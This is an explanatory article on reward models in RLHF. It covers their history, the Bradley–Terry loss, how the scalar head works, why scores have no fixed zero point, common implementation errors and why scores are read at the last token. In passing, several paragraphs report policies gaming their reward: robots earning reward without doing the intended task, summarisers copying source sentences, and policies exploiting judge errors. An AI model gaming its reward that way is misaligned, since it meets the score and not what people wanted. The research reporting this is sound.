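# Reward-model scoring in RLHF: how the scalar score is read and how far it can be trusted

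## What a reward model does in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments of what it writes. People read two or more responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give any response a single score, a number that should be higher the more people would like the response. They then train the language model to write responses that score higher. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT in 2022, and the developers of most leading chat models have used some form of it since.

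### Tokens, hidden states and policies

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 50,257 tokens. A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. It writes by picking one, appending it to the text and repeating the process until it produces a special end-of-sequence (EOS) token.

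Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that compute a vector (a list of numbers) called the hidden state at each token position. The 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 has 36 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 1,280 numbers. Attention passes information between positions by taking a weighted mix of their vectors. In a model that writes from left to right, attention is causal, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the sentence "The soup was cold", the hidden state at "soup" depends only on "The soup", while the one at "cold" can depend on all four words. A reward model replaces the final layer that normally turns hidden states into next-token probabilities with one that turns a hidden state into a single number.

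The prompt is the text the language model receives, and the response (many papers write "completion") is the text it produces. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In RLHF, the situation is a prompt, the action is usually a whole response, and the policy is the language model being trained.

### Why researchers turned to a learned score

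Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, so it needs a reward for every trial. Sometimes a designer can write a rule that sets the reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a thermostat that earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Nobody can write a comparable rule for whether a summary is good or a reply is considerate.

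*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty for robots. To reward a robot for scrambling an egg, a designer would have to define success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough version of that function often produces behaviour that earns the reward but isn't what anyone wanted. People can recognise a well-scrambled egg, but having them judge every attempt would take too much of their time when training requires hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The paper's solution is to fit a model to a small number of human judgments and use its output as the reward for everything else.

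People judged by choosing between two video clips, each lasting one to two seconds, because they found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than absolute scores. With 700 choices, simulated robots came close to the performance they reached when trained on the true reward function. With 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, a task for which no reward function existed.

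Two years later, OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. Labellers picked the best of four continuations written by GPT-2. For continuing fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, 5,000 choices were enough to train a model whose text labellers preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. The practical reason to learn a score is that a reward model can rate far more text than people do. The policy wrote two million continuations during training, so the reward model supplied about 400 scores for every choice a person had made.

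Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 choices, the trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the reward model had learned this shortcut along with the labellers' preferences.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used larger models than earlier work, supervised labellers more closely and collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Researchers had often scored summaries with ROUGE, a formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference but correlates poorly with readers' judgements. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on feedback to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only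 learned to imitate the references. Some of the gain came from the trained policies writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their preference rate by about five points. Stiennon and colleagues also found that people preferred summaries optimised for the reward model's score to those optimised for ROUGE. This is the most direct early evidence that the learned score was worth the effort, because it compares the score with the formula it was meant to replace.

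### The three steps

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summarization to general instruction-following and called the resulting models InstructGPT. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it said it had used the same methods, and the three steps became standard.

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. A language model trained only on web text continues whatever text it is given, so after a question about the capital of France, it may produce more questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers therefore train it further on example responses, with the same next-token objective, until it produces answers instead. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this, with example responses from a team of about 40 contractors.

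To train the reward model, labellers ranked between four and nine responses from the models for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The reward model began as a copy of a fine-tuned model, with the layer that produces next-token probabilities replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training then raised the score of the preferred response in each pair relative to the other. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because training at the larger size could be unstable. Labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so some comparisons conflict and no set of scores could fit them all.

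The last step trains the policy, which starts as the fine-tuned model, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue", and the policy writes one response about sunlight bouncing around in the air and another about the wavelength dependence of Rayleigh scattering. If the reward model gives the first 1.3 and the second 0.2 (invented numbers), the training algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that responses like the first become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues did this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. The roughly 31,000 prompts in this step had no human labels, so human judgment influenced the policy at this stage only through the score.

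Labellers preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mainly their labellers and themselves, and they did not equate those preferences with human values in general.

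### Checkers, written judgments and direct preference optimisation

A scalar reward model, the kind Ouyang and colleagues used, takes a prompt and a response and returns one number with no explanation. Developers now have other ways to get a training signal, one of which has led to much of the recent progress in language models.

A learned score is unnecessary when a program can decide whether an answer is right. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a deterministic check. In the experiments of *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), a program extracts the final answer from the response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the known solution. A match earns 1, and an answer that is wrong or that the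 program cannot parse earns 0. For 17 × 6, a response ending in 102 earns 1 and one ending in 112 earns 0, however clearly either is written. Because the check doesn't judge writing quality, the policy cannot exploit errors in that judgment, but the check also cannot rank two correct answers by clarity. No such check exists for tasks like writing a letter of condolence.

A generative reward model evaluates responses as a scalar one does, but writes its judgment as text. *RRC* (2026) treats these as the two mainstream types of reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a generative one. The judge, a 235-billion-parameter language model, receives the conversation and two candidate responses, reasons in writing about the strengths and weaknesses of each, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. NVIDIA compared every pair of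 responses to a prompt this way. Sixteen responses would require 120 written judgments, whereas a scalar model would need sixteen passes. The policy's training algorithm still needs a number for each response, so the developers have to combine the pairwise results into a single score per response.

Sources disagree on whether the extra computation produces better judgments. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) credits generative reward models with greater accuracy as well as interpretability. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which they generalised better than scalar models, and gives this as a reason for using one, because a judge that generalises better leaves the policy fewer mistakes to exploit. Lambert, however, writes that generative models tend to score below existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks. The generative models Lambert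 cites date from 2024 and early 2025, before NVIDIA trained its much larger judge with reinforcement learning, so this finding may be out of date for the strongest models, though it may well still hold for small ones that need little computation.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model altogether and trains the policy on the preference pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual RLHF objective, a high score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best policy under that objective has a known form: it takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives

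$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model and $Z(x)$ the rescaling factor. That factor depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt. What remains is a comparison that needs only the two language models' own probabilities.

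If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, the implicit scores are $0.1 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.07$ and about $-0.07$. Under the standard model of preferences, which converts a difference in scores into a probability, the gap of 0.14 corresponds to a 53% chance that a person prefers the first response. At the start of training, the gap was zero and the chance was 50%. DPO keeps adjusting the policy so that these probabilities fit the labellers' choices.

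DPO is attractive because it is simpler. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) points out that RLHF with PPO has to hold three or four models in memory and generate new responses throughout training. DPO needs no generation during training, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also lists better stability as a benefit. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO-based RLHF on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. However, standard DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, with no reward model to score what the policy generates as it changes. Lambert reports that methods based on reinforcement learning have kept an advantage, though they take more effort, but says the advantage is hard to quantify.

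### Where scalar reward models remain in use

RLHF once made up nearly all of a language model's training after the initial stage. By late 2026 it is one stage among several, and training with verifiable rewards takes a growing share of the computation. Developers still use scalar reward models where quality is a matter of preference. Lambert still calls them the most common kind of reward model and says that most preference tuning relies on them. Developers also use them outside reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, they generate many responses, keep those with the highest scores and fine-tune the language model on them.

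Many training recipes combine several reward signals. The final training stage of DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that made verifiable rewards popular in 2025, used checkers for reasoning problems and preference-trained reward models for general requests. NVIDIA's move to a generative judge for its RLHF stage shows that the scalar model can be replaced there. Other leading developers do not publish their full recipes, so it is hard to tell how far they have made the same change.

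A scalar reward model outputs only a number, with no reasoning that a developer could inspect. To use the number, developers need to know which of the many hidden states it comes from, what its size means, and what happens when the code picks the wrong position. They also need to know how far they can trust it, both on responses like those the labellers compared and on responses from a policy trained solely to increase it.

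## The scalar reward head and what its number means

The scalar reward head is the layer that produces a reward model's single output. It replaces the language model's vocabulary layer, which multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get one number for every token in the vocabulary. Like that layer, the reward head is usually linear. Developers keep the rest of the language model, so the reward model starts with what the language model had learned about text.

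### From hidden state to score

The head computes

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot \mathrm{LN}(h) + b,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state that the last transformer layer produces, normally at the final token of the prompt and response together. The weights $w$ are a list of learned numbers as long as $h$, and the bias $b$ is one more number. LN is the normalisation step that already sat between the last layer and the vocabulary layer. In Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain.

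For example, the hidden state $h = (2, -1, 0, 1)$ has a root mean square of $\sqrt{6/4} \approx 1.22$. With all gains equal to 1, the normalised vector is about $(1.63, -0.82, 0, 0.82)$. If $w = (0.5, -0.5, 1, 0)$ and $b = 0$, the score is $0.82 + 0.41 \approx 1.22$. Doubling every entry of $h$ would not change the score, because normalisation removes the vector's length and keeps only its direction.

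The reward head is much smaller than the vocabulary layer it replaces. In the default Llama configuration of Hugging Face's Transformers library, the model has 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The vocabulary layer is a 32,000 × 4,096 matrix with about 131 million weights, while the reward head is a 1 × 4,096 matrix with 4,096 weights. The swap reduces the model from about 6.74 billion parameters to 6.61 billion. For a batch of 8 sequences of 512 tokens, the last layer outputs an 8 × 512 × 4,096 array. The code selects one position per sequence, which leaves an 8 × 4,096 array, and the head turns that into 8 scores. Some implementations apply the head at all 512 positions and then select, with the same result.

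According to Lambert, the most common way to implement a reward model is to use Hugging Face's `AutoModelForSequenceClassification` with `num_labels` set to 1. Hugging Face built the class for tasks such as sorting reviews into negative, neutral and positive. It outputs one number per category, so setting `num_labels` to 1 gives a single score. The Llama version of the class has no bias term, while Lambert's example code has one, but this difference does not affect training, as the gradient below shows.

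The head's weights must be initialised because no earlier training produced them. Huang and colleagues copied their fine-tuned summarisation model and drew each weight of the head from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the length of the hidden state. For $d = 4{,}096$ this is about 0.0156. The entries of a normalised hidden state have a typical size of 1, so the initial score, a sum of 4,096 products, has a typical size of $64 \times 0.0156 \approx 1$. The formula gives the same starting size at any model width. Starting the weights at zero would be worse, because the training signal reaches the lower layers through these weights and would vanish at the first step. Huang and colleagues attribute the $1/(d+1)$ in the original OpenAI paper to a typo, but the two expressions agree if $1/(d+1)$ is a variance.

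### From comparisons to a loss

The labellers' comparisons contain no target scores. To train on them, developers need an assumption that connects scores to choices, and nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

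An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Strengths must be positive and a linear layer can output any number, so one writes $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and treats $r_i$ as the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The strengths 3 and 1 become the scores 1.10 and 0, and $\sigma(1.10) = 0.75$ as before. A score difference is thus the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the first response.

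Training chooses the parameters that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of a whole dataset is a product over pairs, its logarithm is a sum, and flipping the sign turns a maximum into a minimum. The loss for one pair, with $r_c$ for the chosen response and $r_r$ for the rejected one, is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r) = \log\left(1 + e^{r_r - r_c}\right).$$

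Papers use both forms, which are equal. Lambert notes that the logarithm has to be taken before averaging over pairs, since maximising the average probability is a different objective. That objective would penalise a few confident mistakes much less heavily than the average log-probability does.

Writing $p = \sigma(r_c - r_r)$ for the probability that the model gives to the labeller's choice, the derivatives are

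$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_c} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_r} = 1-p, \qquad \nabla_w L = -(1-p)\left[\mathrm{LN}(h_c) - \mathrm{LN}(h_r)\right].$$

Each training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down equally, in proportion to the model's error, $1-p$. The step moves $w$ towards the difference between the two hidden states, and backpropagation changes the hidden states themselves. The derivative with respect to $b$ is $-(1-p) + (1-p) = 0$, so training on comparisons never changes the bias, and omitting it doesn't affect what the model learns.

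| Score gap $r_c - r_r$ | Predicted preference $p$ | Loss | Push on each score $(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4.53 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last row uses a real pair of summaries from Huang and colleagues. Both summarise a Reddit post in which a 22-year-old, five years into a relationship, asks how to stop having feelings for a friend. The paper's 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gives 2.8743 to the summary from a policy trained with PPO and −1.6587 to the human-written reference. The gap is 4.533, so the odds are $e^{4.533} \approx 93$ to 1 and the predicted preference for the policy's summary is 98.9%. If a labeller had chosen the reference instead, the loss for the pair would have been 4.54 and the gradient on each score would have had magnitude 0.99. Only new human judgments can show whether this prediction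 is well calibrated, meaning that people would prefer the policy's summary about 99 times in 100.

The scores also imply predictions about other pairs. The summary from the fine-tuned model, before any reinforcement learning, scored −3.4151, so the reference beats it at odds of about 6 to 1. Odds multiply under the Bradley–Terry model, so the PPO summary beats the fine-tuned model's at about 540 to 1. One score per response cannot represent the preferences of a group of labellers who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

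The Bradley–Terry model is a less obvious fit for preference data than it seems. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that it originated in matching players in games, while preference datasets compare only a limited number of responses, and those sparsely. A chess player's rating rests on many games, but a response may appear in only one comparison, so its score depends on the network generalising from other responses. Sun and colleagues derive a convergence rate for Bradley–Terry reward models built on neural networks, which gives some theoretical support for using the model this way.

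### Why only differences within a prompt have meaning

The loss contains the two scores only as a difference, and both belong to the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, draw the consequence. Take any reward model $r$ and add a quantity $C(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone:

$$\left[r(x,y_c) + C(x)\right] - \left[r(x,y_r) + C(x)\right] = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r).$$

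Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the loss. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so the preference data leave each prompt's zero point undetermined.

As an invented example, suppose two reward models each score the same two responses to "What is the capital of Peru?" and the same two responses to "Write a four-line poem about winter". The second model scores both Peru responses 3 points lower than the first model does, and both poem responses 1 point higher.

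| Response | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Peru, preferred | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Peru, rejected | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| Poem, preferred | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Poem, rejected | −0.8 | 0.2 |

The first model scores both answers about Peru above both poems, and the second does the reverse. Yet both models predict a 62% preference on the first prompt and 88% on the second, so they have the same loss. More comparison data of this kind could not show which model is right about how the Peru answers rank against the poems, because labellers never compare an answer to one prompt with an answer to the other.

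The network's starting weights and the path of training determine whatever the data do not, and the result can differ a lot from run to run. Huang and colleagues trained each of their reward models with four random seeds. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, validation accuracy was 66.9%, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.3 points. The mean score was 0.925, with a standard deviation across seeds of 2.386, which is larger than the typical spread of scores within a single run (1.361). The four models were almost equally good at picking the preferred summary, but their average scores were several points apart. These results cover only the overall average, because Huang and colleagues did not measure how much the offset varies from prompt to prompt.

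Scores from different reward models are no easier to compare. A sample log in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation includes a summary of the same Reddit post, saying roughly that the writer is in love with a friend and does not know how to get rid of the feelings. That summary scored 3.92, while a nearly identical one from the fine-tuned model in Huang and colleagues' paper scored −3.42. If both scores came from one reward model, the gap of 7.3 would mean near-certainty about which summary people prefer, but here it mostly reflects the two models' different zero points.

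Training determines the scale of the scores better than their zero point, because doubling every score would change the predicted preference probabilities and the loss. If three in four labellers prefer one response, the loss is smallest when the score gap is 1.10. But when every label on a pair agrees, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so a model that trains repeatedly on the same pairs can inflate its scores without learning anything new. Most developers limit this by training for a single pass over the data.

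Many uses of the score do not depend on where its zero point is. Picking the best of several responses to one prompt depends only on how their scores rank. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt also leaves the optimal policy under the usual RLHF objective unchanged, because any term that depends only on the prompt cancels when the policy's probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

Other uses do depend on the score's absolute level. A developer who keeps every response that scores above 2 would keep both answers about Peru with the first model in the table, but only the better poem with the second. Huang and colleagues give a fixed reward of −1 to any summary that the policy fails to finish. This is a penalty if ordinary summaries score around 0, but if they score around −5, it rewards the policy for not finishing. Eisenstein and colleagues ran into this problem when combining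 several reward models by taking the lowest or the median score. If one model's scores for a prompt are all five points higher than the others', its scores never affect the minimum.

### Fixing the zero point

The simplest remedy is to subtract an average score. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their reward model after training so that the human-written reference summaries scored 0 on average. Huang and colleagues likewise computed the mean score of the references in their fine-tuning dataset and stored the correction in the head's bias. Training never changes this bias, and setting it by hand doesn't affect any comparison, so they could choose its value freely.

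One constant cannot correct offsets that vary by prompt, though. The reference summary for the Reddit post above scored −1.66, below the average of 0 that this procedure is meant to produce. From that score alone, we can't tell whether the summary is worse than most references or whether all summaries of that post score low.

Eisenstein and colleagues instead add a term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero:

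$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r) + \eta\,(r_c + r_r)^2,$$

with $\eta$ a small positive number. Their printed formula adds the squared term to an objective that training maximises, which taken literally would drive scores away from zero. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, part of the documentation for the company's TRL training library, gives the term the sign that makes it a penalty. The library calls the weight center_rewards_coefficient, recommends 0.01 and leaves the term off by default.

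For the PPO summary and the reference, the scores sum to 1.216, and with $\eta = 0.01$ the penalty is 0.015, slightly more than the preference loss of 0.011. The penalty's derivative with respect to each score is 0.024, while the preference loss's derivatives are only 0.011 in size and have opposite signs. A small gradient step on the total loss therefore lowers both scores, the reference's faster, so the gap widens as the midpoint moves towards zero. Subtracting 0.61 from each score would remove the penalty and leave the predicted preference at 98.9%. In principle, either term can be reduced without increasing the other, because the preference loss depends only on the difference between the scores and the penalty only on their sum. In a real network the same parameters produce both scores, which is a reason to keep $\eta$ small.

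Centring makes the zero point consistent, which let Eisenstein and colleagues take medians across models, but the score still does not measure absolute quality. Zero is the midpoint of the responses labellers compared on a prompt, so two excellent answers both score around zero, as do two terrible ones. In the example of Peru and the poem, perfectly centred scores would be ±0.25 for the answers about Peru and ±1.0 for the poems. The preferred poem would then score higher than the preferred answer about Peru only because it was compared with a weaker response. To learn an absolute level, a model needs labels on single responses, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on such labels do not have this problem.

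For Llama 2, Meta's labellers also recorded how much better the preferred response was, and the loss became $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r - m)$, where the margin $m$ grows with the strength of preference. In the setting that TRL's documentation reproduces, $m$ is 1 for "significantly better", two thirds for "better", one third for "slightly better" and 0 for a negligible difference. A prompt-dependent offset still cancels, so the margin doesn't affect the zero point. But the model needs a larger gap to reach the same loss, so $\sigma(r_c - r_r)$ will tend to overstate how often people prefer the chosen response. Some training algorithms also rescale scores across a batch, or across several responses to one prompt, before using them, which discards part of the zero point and unit.

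### Errors in the head

A newly attached head has random weights, but the software will still compute scores with it. When someone loads Llama 3.2 1B as a sequence classifier, Transformers prints a warning, quoted in the Hugging Face forum thread *LlamaForSequenceClassification class and its results?*, that lists score.weight as newly initialised and advises training the model before using it. This warning is expected at the start of reward-model training. If it appears when someone loads a finished reward model, the files contained no head that the library recognised, and the scores are meaningless.

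Scores from a randomly initialised head look normal. With the default initialisation in Transformers (a standard deviation of 0.02), a model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states would produce scores that vary between responses and have a typical size of about 1.3. Averaged over random draws, such a head ranks exactly half of all pairs correctly, because $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely and rank every pair in opposite orders. A quick test is to load the model twice without fixing the random seed and score the same response each time; the scores should match. In another thread, *CodeLama LlamaForSequenceClassification*, a user whose results changed at inference suspected that the head had not been saved with the rest of the model.

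This error is easier to make with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train while the original model stays frozen, which saves memory. The head is new, so it has to be trained and stored with the adapter, but the software may treat it as part of the frozen model. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* documentation strongly recommends listing the head explicitly, with `modules_to_save=["score"]`, when the starting point is an ordinary language model.

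Leaving the reward head out of the trained and saved modules is hard to notice during training, because the adapter can compensate. It learns to move the hidden states of good responses along the frozen head's random direction, so the loss falls and accuracy rises. When the model is reloaded, the library draws a new random head. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.016, so nearly everything the adapter learned has little effect on the new head's score. The usual symptom is a model that validated well during training but performs near chance once reloaded.

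A third error is to leave num_labels at its default of 2. The example in the April 2025 version of Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* loaded GPT-2 without setting the option. In the forum thread *Training RewardTrainer*, a user asked whether this mattered, since a reward model should need only one score.

Training still runs with two outputs. The standard code subtracts the rejected outputs from the chosen ones and averages the loss over everything, so it trains two reward heads side by side on the same comparisons. The problem arises later, when other code interprets the two numbers. A program that assumes a classifier with the categories "bad" and "good" would convert them into probabilities that sum to one. If a strong response gets 2.9 and 2.7 and a weak one gets −1.6 and −1.8, both come out at 55% and 45%, which hides the difference in quality. TRL now automatically sets the option to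 1 when it loads the model by name.

### Larger heads, and where the score forms

Some reward models are designed with more than one output. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3, has a head with 19 outputs, one for each objective. A gating network computes a weight for each objective from the prompt, and the score is the weighted sum of the outputs. Because the weights change with the prompt, no single direction $w$ defines a good response. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward also has a head with several outputs.

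Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which has an ordinary scalar head. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running sum, and the sum after the last layer is the hidden state $h$. Nadaf applied each model's head to the sum after earlier layers to see what the score would be if the network stopped there. For ArmoRM, Nadaf used the average of the 19 output directions. The test data were about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, and covered helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity.

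In Skywork, the score gap between the preferred and rejected response first reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network, around layer 29 of 32, for all four kinds of pair. In ArmoRM, this happened between 64% and 78% of the way through and varied much more from pair to pair. Skywork's average gaps were also about a hundred times larger, ranging from 4.5 to 9.4, compared with 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. Read as log-odds, a gap of 0.08 would mean a 52% preference, which greatly understates the reliability of a model that Nadaf found to be right on 94% of a small diagnostic set. A score gap can be read as log-odds only if the model's final output was fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss, and only in that output's own units.

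The model may compute a preference earlier than this method detects it, because the method only detects preferences that lie along $w$, and earlier layers could represent them in some other direction. Nadaf's second experiment supports this possibility. Because $h$ is a sum, the score splits into a contribution from each component, and in Skywork the last three feed-forward blocks contribute most. For one helpfulness pair they added 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91. Nadaf then replaced each component's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected one and measured how far the score moved. The first layers had the largest effects, at 30.31 for the first feed-forward block and 11.53 for the second, while the late blocks had almost none. The ranking of components by contribution and the ranking by replacement effect had an average correlation of −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM.

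These correlations come from only one pair in each of three categories, so their exact values mean little. The large early effects are unsurprising, since corrupting the first layer damages everything computed from it. Still, the mismatch is large enough to show that the blocks that add most to the score are not necessarily the ones that determine it.

Nadaf also compared the direction $w$ with directions for concepts such as agreement and verbosity, estimated from contrasting texts. In Skywork, $w$ had a cosine similarity of 0.34 with agreement, 0.32 with verbosity and 0.29 with helpfulness, all far above the 0.016 typical of random directions. Confidence (0.26) and hedging (0.25) had almost equal similarities although they are near opposites, which suggests that the estimated directions share some component unrelated to their names. The similarities therefore may not mean that the model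 rewards agreement or verbosity. In direct tests on two pairs each, Skywork also gave lower scores to the more confident and the more sycophantic versions.

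## Why the score is read at the last token

A transformer computes a hidden state at every position, so the reward head could produce a score at any token. Developers almost always use only the score at the last token, because causal attention lets only that position draw on the whole response and because the training loss includes only that score.

### The argument from causal attention

Causal attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier ones, however many layers the model has, because those earlier vectors contain nothing from later in the text either. For a prompt $x$ and a response of $T$ tokens, the head's output at position $t$ of the response is

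$$s_t = w \cdot \mathrm{LN}(h_t) + b, \qquad h_t = f(x, y_1, \dots, y_t).$$

Only at $t = T$ does the output depend on the whole response.

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the two responses are "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney", with each word treated as one token. The hidden states at "is" are identical in the two responses, so a head applied at that position gives both the same score and predicts a 50% preference, whatever its weights. Training cannot correct this, because the gradient for $w$ is proportional to the difference between the two normalised hidden states, which is zero, and the gradients for the lower layers cancel in the same way. At the last word the hidden states differ, so the gradient for $w$ is nonzero and training can separate the scores.

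Most pairs of responses diverge much earlier than this, but a score read early would still leave out everything after that point. If a response describes a medicine correctly for three paragraphs and then gives ten times the right dose, only a score read after the error can reflect it.

Causal attention allows the last hidden state to summarise the response, but the loss determines whether it does. The Bradley–Terry loss contains one output per response, $s_T$, so its derivative with respect to every earlier output is zero. Training still changes the earlier hidden states, because the last position draws on them through attention. It makes them more useful as inputs to the last position, but does not train their own product with $w$ towards any particular value.

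The earlier outputs are therefore by-products. Because $h_t$ does not depend on later tokens, $s_t$ is the score the model would give if the response stopped at token $t$. But labellers normally compare whole responses, so the model has no training data on how good "The capital is" would be as an answer.

The last position is special only because attention is causal. In BERT, an encoder model, attention runs in both directions, so every position can draw on the whole text. BERT's input begins with a special classification token, and classifiers built on BERT commonly read the hidden state there. In a causal model, that first token could draw only on itself, so its hidden state would be the same for every input.

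*Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compared reading the first and last tokens, using Llama 3.2 3B on two classification tasks. With a learnable classification token at the start, the model did barely better than chance on a task with five categories and collapsed on one with fourteen. Reading the last token gave F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.853 and 0.866. These models were text classifiers, but reward models built on causal LLMs have the same constraint, because a token at the start cannot use information from the text after it.

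### What the outputs look like before the end

Huang and colleagues printed the head's output at each token of one summary. A 1-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO wrote the summary, and a reward model of the same size scored it.

| Token | Output at that token |
|---|---|
| Be | −4.87 |
| en | −4.47 |
| with | −5.85 |
| GF | −4.99 |
| for | −7.04 |
| 5 | −6.57 |
| … | … |
| leave | −4.63 |
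| me | −3.93 |
| alone | −1.83 |
| ? | 0.24 |
| EOS | 0.65 |

The summary's score is 0.65. Huang and colleagues found that the outputs before the EOS token were almost always negative in every example they looked at, across all their policies and reward models. Most of these earlier outputs lie several points below the final one. This gap matters more than the negative sign, because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary.

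The −7.04 at "for" is the output for a summary that breaks off after "Been with GF for". The training data contain no judgments of such a summary, so the score does not show that "for" was a poor choice of word. The rise from −1.83 to 0.24 at the question mark also does not show that a question mark is worth two points. The hidden state at that token may resemble that of a finished summary, but the loss does not require the output there to be accurate.

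Averaging or summing the outputs would obscure the last one, which is the only one that training has fitted. The eleven outputs in the table have a mean of −3.94 and a sum of −43.29. Suppose that every output before the last is −4. A poor response has 10 such tokens and a final score of −1, while a good one has 40 and a final score of 3. The sums are −41 and −157, and the means are −3.73 and −3.83. Both methods rank the poor response higher, because the good response is longer and so includes more untrained values.

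Averages can mislead even when each output has its own training target. In *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to judge each step, and used it to pick the best of 30 attempts at a problem that required several tool calls. Choosing the attempt with the highest single step score gave a correct answer 60% of the time, compared with 26% for the highest average. Averaging lowered the scores of attempts in which the language model had made early mistakes but later corrected them.

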